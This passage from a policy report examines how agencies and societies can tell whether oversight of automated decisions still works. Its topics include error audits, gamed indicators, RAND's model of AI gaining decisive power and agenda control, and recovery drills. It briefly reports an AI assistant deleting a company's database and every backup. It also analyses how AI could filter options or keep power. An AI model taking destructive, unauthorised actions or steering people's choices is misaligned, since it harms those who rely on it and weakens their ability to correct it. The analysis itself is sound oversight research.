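An agency can extend a seeded-error test by tracking what happens to each planted error after a reviewer catches it. If reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors but the agency acts on only half of those within a month, only 40 percent are both caught and acted on in that time. The agency could also plant 20 similar refusals and see whether anyone questions the rule behind them. Both tests are limited because admitting a planted error has none of the consequences that admitting a real one may have, such as back payments, lawsuits or an embarrassed minister. The agency's record on real appeals, including whether it corrected the faulty rules they exposed, is therefore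 better evidence of its willingness to act.

### What insurers leave out of their figures

Since March 2026, American health insurers in several government-regulated markets have had to publish figures on prior authorization. KFF found that the rules leave large gaps, and the missing information is a useful guide to what any agency or company should disclose.

Insurers have to publish percentages but not the numbers behind them. An insurer that overturned 80 percent of appealed denials might have reversed 4 out of 5 or 40,000 out of 50,000. If it reports zero percent, it may have rejected every appeal or received none. Readers cannot calculate the appeal rate, so they cannot use the overturn rate to judge how many errors went uncorrected. Medicare Advantage insurers report these counts to the government separately, but the lack of counts is more serious in other markets.

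The figures also combine all medical services except prescription drugs, so the average can hide a very high denial rate for one treatment. "Gold card" programs, which exempt doctors whose requests an insurer nearly always approves, can also distort the rate. In an invented example, an insurer denies 2 percent of 600 requests from trusted doctors and 20 percent of 400 requests from other doctors, for an overall denial rate of 9.2 percent. If the insurer exempts the trusted doctors, the published rate rises to 20 percent, although the number of denials falls from 92 to 80.

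Insurers need to publish only the mean and median of their response times. The median for standard requests was about one day, but insurers do not have to report how many requests missed the legal deadline.

Privacy rules can also create gaps in the data. People with Affordable Care Act marketplace insurance filed at least 5,881 appeals to outside reviewers in 2024, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*. The published data leave out small values, so KFF could not calculate how often the reviewers upheld the insurer's decision. Combining several years of data before publication would avoid some of these omissions.

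Useful disclosure would include the number of requests, denials, appeals and reversals, broken down by type of service and stage of appeal. It would also include the number of late decisions, the number of people exempt from the process, and the results of a random audit. To learn anything about automation, readers would also need to know which decisions involved software.

A rule the US government proposed in 2026 would require insurers to publish counts, use the same denominators, and report how many requests they still denied after appeal. It would not require them to break the figures down by service. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report how many decisions they made with technology such as AI.

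Massachusetts has used more detailed figures to change its rules. In 2025 it required insurers in its private market to submit counts for each type of service. It later banned prior authorization for many services from doctors in an insurer's network, including some that insurers had nearly always approved.

### When a measure becomes a target

Staff can improve any of these indicators without correcting more errors, and they have a reason to if managers reward them for the number. In 2017 the British Department for Work and Pensions revealed an indicator it used to monitor *mandatory reconsideration*, the internal review that comes before a benefit appeal: "80 per cent of the original decisions are to be upheld" (The Independent, *Department for Work and Pensions 'has outrageous target' to reject 80%*). Staff upheld 87.5 percent of decisions in the year to March 2017, but 63 percent of claimants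 who went on to a tribunal won (Benefits and Work, *dwp staff expected to turn down 80 of mandatory reconsiderations*).

Speaking for the government in *Social Security Benefits*, Newton (2017) said there had never been a target. She said the department used the 80 percent figure internally to find areas where first decisions might be poor. This use is sensible because frequent reversals can reveal poor first decisions. But a reviewer who believes her managers want 80 percent can reach that figure by rejecting good cases.

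The high tribunal success rate does not prove that reviewers did this, because people with strong cases may have been more likely to continue and some brought new evidence. But a parliamentary committee had heard that reviewers "rubber stamp" decisions. Disability Rights UK's *Victory for claimants as Government agrees to reform PIP & ESA process* reports that the department dropped the measure after the committee's questions.

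A target for one kind of error can also increase another. SNAP's *payment error rate* counts benefits that are too high or too low, but leaves out people whom the state wrongly refused. FRAC points out that a state that refused everyone would have a payment error rate of zero. USDA (2026) reports a national rate of 10.62 percent for fiscal year 2025, well above the 6 percent threshold set by Congress. From 2027, a state's payment error rate will determine whether it must pay 5 to 15 percent of benefit costs.

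States face no comparable financial penalty for wrongful refusals, and in 2018 Congress abolished bonuses for states that performed well on this measure. FRAC blames this imbalance for recent falls in the number of people receiving SNAP, including a 50 percent drop in Arizona. The incentive exists, but other changes to the program could also have contributed to the falls.

The next table lists one way to manipulate each indicator and labels the warning it gives as early, late or ambiguous. An early indicator can reveal a problem before many people complain, while a late one reveals it only after people have waited or won their cases. An ambiguous indicator requires other evidence to interpret. These labels are judgments based on how each indicator works.

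| Indicator | Kind of warning | How to meet a target without correcting more errors |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate in random audits | Early | Check decisions against the records that produced them |
| Seeded-error detection | Early | Tell reviewers what planted cases look like |
| Access to a human with authority | Early | Transfer callers to managers who have no time to act |
| Backlog per reviewer | Early | Close cases without reading them properly |
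| Time to remedy against time to harm | Late | Decide easy cases first |
| Rule correction | Late | Record faulty rules as one-off mistakes |
| Appeal rate | Ambiguous | Record appeals as general inquiries |
| Overturn rate | Ambiguous | Reject good appeals, or settle them before they count |
| Override rate | Ambiguous | Change trivial details |

Outside auditors can make manipulation harder by choosing the samples and planting the errors themselves. Managers can also avoid basing pay or discipline on a single number. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* stresses that overriding the software should not hurt the careers of staff whose managers also measure how many cases they process.

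### Have any of these indicators predicted a failure?

None of the studies above tested whether a change in these indicators predicts a later failure. The unemployment audits measure wrong refusals well, but they do not show that a rise in wrong refusals gives early warning of a larger breakdown. The closest evidence is the link between investigated complaints and later inspection results at American nursing homes, which may not apply to appeals against software.

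Robodebt is an example in hindsight. At the end of 2017, almost two years before the government abandoned averaging, the rule-correction rate for successful appeals about averaging was still zero. But this is one case, chosen because it failed, so we can't tell from it how often the same pattern occurs at agencies that later correct themselves.

Researchers could test the indicators on old records from agencies with known failures and from similar agencies with no known failures. The second group might have undiscovered failures, so some apparent false alarms could be correct.

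A better test would have agencies set thresholds before anyone knows the result. Caputo proposes that agencies keep a file on each government AI system, recording whether human reviewers actually use their discretion, how the agency will detect a decline in performance, and what level will trigger a review. An agency could add a threshold for its own reviewers, such as catching fewer than 70 percent of errors. If many agencies published their thresholds in advance, researchers could later count the failures each indicator predicted, the failures it missed, and its false alarms.

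## How could a society tell whether it can still reverse its dependence?

If an agency's appeals and reviews no longer correct enough errors, the agency can repair its software or stop using it. Both become harder as its dependence grows, and a society that has handed thousands of decisions to software might eventually be unable to take them back. Researchers have modeled this point of no return, but nobody has located it in practice. Researchers can more easily find out how long one service would take to recover without its software, and there are real figures from a few large failures.

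### Counting the groups that can decide

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report from the American research organization RAND, uses *social choice theory*, the mathematics of group decisions. Its model is built on the *decisive coalition*, a group whose members get their way whenever they all agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

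In an invented example, five officials at the housing-benefit agency decide by majority vote whether to change how the software treats back wages. Any three or more of them form a decisive coalition, so there are 16 such coalitions. Only the ten groups of three are minimal, because a larger group could lose a member and still win.

The agency then replaces two officials with AI systems that always vote together. A decision still takes three votes. The AI pair can win with any one of the three remaining people, and the people can win without the AI only if all three agree, so there are four minimal coalitions. The table extends the example to other numbers of AI systems. Its last column gives the chance that one person's vote decides the outcome if the other people each vote at random and the AI systems vote together at random.

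| AI systems on the committee | Minimal coalitions | Minimal coalitions with only people | Chance that one person's vote decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 37.5% |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition. In the example, the number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to one, and their composition changes from all people to all AI, but their size stays at three. The first replacement leaves each person as likely as before to cast the deciding vote, but the third leaves two people with votes that can never change the outcome. Moon and Boudreaux want institutions to track the metrics over time, partly to detect this kind of acceleration.

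They describe three ways people can lose influence. *AI enfranchisement* gives AI systems decision-making power, as on this committee. *Human disenfranchisement* removes people from decisions. For instance, if the agency cut its committee to three officials and added no AI, any two could decide, so the size of a minimal coalition would fall from three to two. In *AI agenda control*, AI influences which options people get to consider.

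In the model's *terminal state*, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The committee reaches this state on its own decisions when it has three AI members. Social choice theorists have names for similar arrangements. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) calls a rule oligarchic if the winning coalitions are one group and every larger group that contains it. *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016) calls the sole member of a decisive coalition a dictator.

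The number of minimal coalitions has to be considered together with who is in them. A jury that must be unanimous has only one, made up of all the jurors, so having a single minimal coalition is not always a bad sign. The committee's terminal state is also reversible if a minister can dismiss the three AI members. People would lose that option only if the coalition could also decide whether to keep itself in power.

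### Options that never reach a vote

This count could miss agenda control entirely. Suppose all five committee members are people, but an AI assistant reads 40 proposals and forwards only three to them. If it leaves out the proposal to repair the back-wages fault, nobody can vote for it, yet the committee still has ten minimal coalitions made up entirely of people. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms because people would not know which options the AI had excluded.

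Software could also control a result without leaving anything out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) describes a voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the 18th century. It can arise when three officials rank three options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official 1 | Repair the software | Replace it | Leave it alone |
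| Official 2 | Replace it | Leave it alone | Repair the software |
| Official 3 | Leave it alone | Repair the software | Replace it |

Two of the three officials prefer repairing the software to replacing it, two prefer replacing it to leaving it alone, and two prefer leaving it alone to repairing it. If they vote on two options and then vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins. An assistant with access to their preferences could therefore choose the result by setting the order, even if all three voted honestly.

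The economist Kenneth Arrow's framework, the basis of much of social choice theory, takes the voters and the options as given. A count of coalitions could account for the agenda by treating a group as decisive only if the group could also put its preferred option to a vote. By that standard, the five officials would not be decisive on repairs.

Another approach is to measure what advice does to a person's results. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models someone who receives advice from an AI system that has no vote and no power to act. It defines her loss as

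loss = *V*<sub>alone</sub> − *V*<sub>advised</sub>.

*V*<sub>alone</sub> is what a person could have achieved without the adviser, and *V*<sub>advised</sub> is what she can expect to achieve with it, both judged by the goals she had at the start. Under the paper's assumptions, the more influence the adviser gains, the worse the result she could secure by ignoring it. An agency that wanted to use this measure would need a record of how well its staff decided cases before it adopted the software.

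### Who is decisive in a real agency?

The RAND metrics require someone to identify the decisive groups. This is straightforward in a parliament with published voting rules, but harder in a benefit agency. A caseworker there may have the formal power to reject any of the software's results but only have time to check a fifth of them, in which case she isn't really deciding the rest.

The software's supplier presents the opposite problem, because it has power that isn't written into any voting rule. If only the supplier can edit the code, every coalition that can change how the software counts back wages must include the supplier. The head of the agency, the minister and a tribunal could all agree on a correction and still need the supplier's cooperation. A fallback or a second product would create a decisive coalition without the supplier. This gives dependence a fairly exact meaning within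 the model: an agency depends on a supplier to the extent that no group can get the work done without that supplier.

The same supplier may have no say over the agency's budget or who runs it. In real institutions, different groups are usually decisive on different questions, so an analyst assessing how close an agency is to the terminal state must first choose which decisions to include. Someone who looked only at software changes might conclude that the supplier controlled everything.

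Boudreaux suggests indirect warning signs, including how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI handles. The override rate is hard to interpret on its own. An agency could learn more by trying to stop the software for a day and recording whose permission it needed, who refused, and who had to take over the software's work.

Moon and Boudreaux also want policymakers to consider a minimum level of human participation in high-stakes decisions. An agency might meet a minimum headcount with reviewers who have only a minute for each case, so the requirement would also need to cover reviewers' time and authority. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models affect human decision-making.

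### How long would it take to go back?

Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to recover control. AI systems that held power might not return it, people might no longer have the necessary skills, and removing AI from many institutions would be expensive and complicated. The last two can be measured today. RAND recommends that organizations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and the following measures would help with that assessment.

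| Measure | How to obtain it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to restore an acceptable service | Switch the software off in a drill and time the recovery | Staff prepare for an announced drill |
| Share of normal work the fallback can handle | Count the cases staff complete during the drill | A short drill misses fatigue and a growing backlog |
| Staff able to work without the system | Ask them to decide real cases by hand | Training records count people who have forgotten |
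| Cost and time of changing supplier | Move a sample of records and process them in another product | The sample leaves out unusual cases |
| Past withdrawals | List the systems the institution has dropped and how long each took | The easiest systems to drop are overrepresented |

Ireland's public health service learned how long it would take to recover its computer systems only when it faced a real emergency. On May 14, 2021, after criminals encrypted many of its computers, it shut down its entire network, and hospital staff went back to paper. The attackers handed over a decryption key six days later. Even with the key, the service did not finish decrypting its servers and restoring 99 percent of its applications until September 21, 130 days after the shutdown. An independent review by the accounting firm PwC found that the service had no detailed plan for recovering from an attack on that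 scale. Doctors kept treating patients throughout, so the fallback to paper worked to some extent, but many patients had appointments canceled.

A backup offers little protection if the same fault can destroy it. The Washington Stand's *When the Machine Decides* (2026), an opinion piece from an advocacy group, describes an AI assistant that deleted the customer database of a company called PocketOS, along with every backup, in nine seconds. The company lost three months of reservations and payment records. It eventually recovered the data, but the article does not report how long this took.

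Drills are also useful because a fallback can disappear gradually. Suppose the benefit agency receives 1,000 claims a day, 250 of them from people who could lose their homes within weeks. Twelve caseworkers can still calculate claims by hand, at 24 a day each, so together they could process 288 claims, enough to cover all the urgent ones. After one caseworker retires, they could process 264. After a second retires, they could process only 240, and the agency can no longer pay every urgent claim by hand, although its software, budget and written contingency plan have not changed.

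Even with all twelve, an outage of ten working days would leave 7,120 claims waiting. If the agency then processed 200 more claims a day than it received, it would need another seven weeks to catch up. The length of the outage therefore understates how long claimants would wait.

Changing supplier can take much longer than moving the records. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved most of its 5.2 million customers from a system it rented from its former owner, Lloyds, to one built by its new owner, Sabadell. The records transferred successfully, but the new platform failed immediately and locked many people out of their accounts. Service did not return to normal until December, and the bank put that year's cost at £330 million. A test that covered only the data transfer would have missed most of the problem.

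Other changes have gone better. In 2025 the German state of Schleswig-Holstein moved more than 40,000 government mailboxes from Microsoft's software to open-source alternatives in about six months, although some staff complained of disruption. Email is easier to replace than a benefit system because many email products follow the same technical standards. The move is evidence that a government can leave a dominant supplier, but weaker evidence that it can replace specialized software written for one agency.

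An institution's past withdrawals show how well it can withdraw systems, but only systems of the same kinds. England replaced its exam grades within days, whereas Idaho has spent years replacing its Medicaid formula. An agency that has never withdrawn a system may have had no reason to, or may have been unable to.

Tests at individual agencies can also make a society look better prepared than it is. Twenty agencies might each plan to rehire 25 retired caseworkers in an emergency. If only 100 are available, only four agencies could carry out the plan at once. A government could discover this shortage by running a drill at several agencies on the same day. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend that governments buy from a wider range of suppliers, which would make it less likely that all twenty agencies would need help at the same time.

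### What the dashboards measure

A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers on July 19, 2024. American Airlines was running nearly normally by the end of the weekend. Delta canceled about 7,000 flights over five days, largely because its crew-assignment software could not catch up. Both airlines used CrowdStrike, so a survey of adoption would not have distinguished between them.

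Most dashboards of AI's influence rely on this kind of information. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched its AI Economic Indicators in June with three dashboards. According to MeriTalk SLG's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Launches AI Economic Indicators Platform*, they track employment, whether AI is transforming the economy, and how many workers and firms use it. These are worth measuring, but none of them shows whether a firm could stop using AI.

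The AI Delegation Curve, described in *delegation curve*, is a single index covering nine areas, including content moderation, customer support and algorithmic trading. It combines direct evidence of automated work with substitutes such as adoption surveys, and labels a score of 75 or more "autonomous". Its creators caution that the score is not the percentage of human decisions made by AI. The score would also be a poor guide to whether people can stop an automated system or do its work without it. Computers carry out most stock trades, yet American exchanges were able to stop all trading for 15 minutes on each of four days in March 2020, when prices fell sharply, although they could not have run the market by hand.

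*Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society, and cites Kulveit and colleagues' argument about gradual disempowerment. But the forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that adoption figures rarely distinguish uses that give people more power from uses that take it away. Even if every programmer used AI to write code, for example, they might all be getting more of what they wanted. The post suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job.

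Some projects come closer to measuring dependence or control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) rates conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude for signs of reliance. At the lowest level, the user functions normally without access, while at a higher level she struggles to function and becomes distressed when the AI is unavailable. How someone would cope without the tool is the right question to ask about dependence, although a conversation can only suggest the answer. The Collective Intelligence Project's survey, described in *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators*, asks people every two months about AI agents acting without human oversight. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes measuring the power of the companies and other actors that shape AI.

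Adoption, dependence and lost control need separate measures because any of them can be high while another is low.

| | Question | Possible measure | A case in which it differs from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | How widely do people use the system? | Share of decisions that involve it | Many American courts use risk scores, but some have dropped them easily |
| Dependence | How hard would it be to do without? | Time and cost to restore the service by other means | The European Commission kept Microsoft 365, but a regulator still got its data transfers changed |
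| Lost control | Can people still change what it does? | Share of known faults that lead to a changed rule | The Australian government could do without Robodebt, but tribunal rulings did not stop it |

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the influence people have now from their chance of keeping or regaining it. It describes permanent disempowerment as a loss of influence with no realistic way of ever restoring it, and does not assume that dependence leads to this outcome. A country might have little control over an AI system during an emergency but be able to regain it within a month. Another might have full control today but no staff who could take over after a failure. A measure of present influence alone would rank the second country higher.

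### Is there a point of no return?

Nobody has found an empirical threshold beyond which a society cannot reverse its dependence on AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) still lists the search for such thresholds among the research priorities it takes from Kulveit and colleagues. RAND's terminal state is a mathematical possibility that Boudreaux calls hypothetical.

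*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how a tipping point could arise. In the model, good decisions require both general knowledge that a community shares and specific knowledge of one's own situation. People who learn for themselves also add to the shared knowledge. The MIT Stone Center explains that accurate AI advice gives them less reason to learn, so the shared knowledge can shrink. Moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall, but very accurate AI can do more harm than good. The working paper is theoretical and does not measure how close any real community is to its tipping point.

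Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, offer a number. They model human skill, *H*, on a scale from 0 to 1:

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*.

*D* is the share of work that people delegate to AI, *α* is how fast they learn through practice, and *β* is how fast they forget. The number *ε*, normally 0.01, lets people relearn a skill from nothing. In a second equation, delegation grows when AI is more capable than people and when others are delegating too. In simulations, average skill stays above 0.80 while AI capability is below 0.80 on the same scale. It falls to 0.59 at a capability of 0.85 and to 0.16 at 0.90. If people have to do 20 percent of their tasks without AI when its capability is 0.90, their skill settles at about 0.31, and at 40 percent it settles at 0.53.

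The evidence behind the model is much weaker than readers might assume from these figures. Park and colleagues estimated the speed of forgetting from four studies, using one observed decline from each, so the curve was bound to fit. They treated the whole fall in detection in one of these, the Polish colonoscopy study, as lost skill, although the fall may have had other causes. They also fitted the model to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, but they place the technology behind those scores in the safe region, so this fit cannot test what happens past the threshold. Park and colleagues themselves call the threshold a hypothesis.

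Their own equation also casts doubt on their claim that the loss is practically irreversible. If everyone stopped delegating (*D* = 0), skill would climb from zero to half its maximum in about 4.6/*α* units of time. Under complete delegation, skill would fall from its maximum to 1 percent in about 4.6/*β*. If people learn as fast as they forget, they would regain half of their skill in about the time it took to lose nearly all of it. Recovery could be far too slow in an emergency, but the loss would not be permanent. In the model, skill stays low mainly because people keep delegating.

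The equation also leaves out places where a skill survives. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite positioning seemed to have replaced it, and resumed in 2015 over fears that an enemy could disrupt the satellites. The Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for commercial ships, had never stopped teaching it and could help the Naval Academy bring it back. A benefit agency that had lost its last experienced caseworker might learn from a neighboring agency that still paid some claims by hand, but not if every agency had bought the same software and let its experienced caseworkers go.
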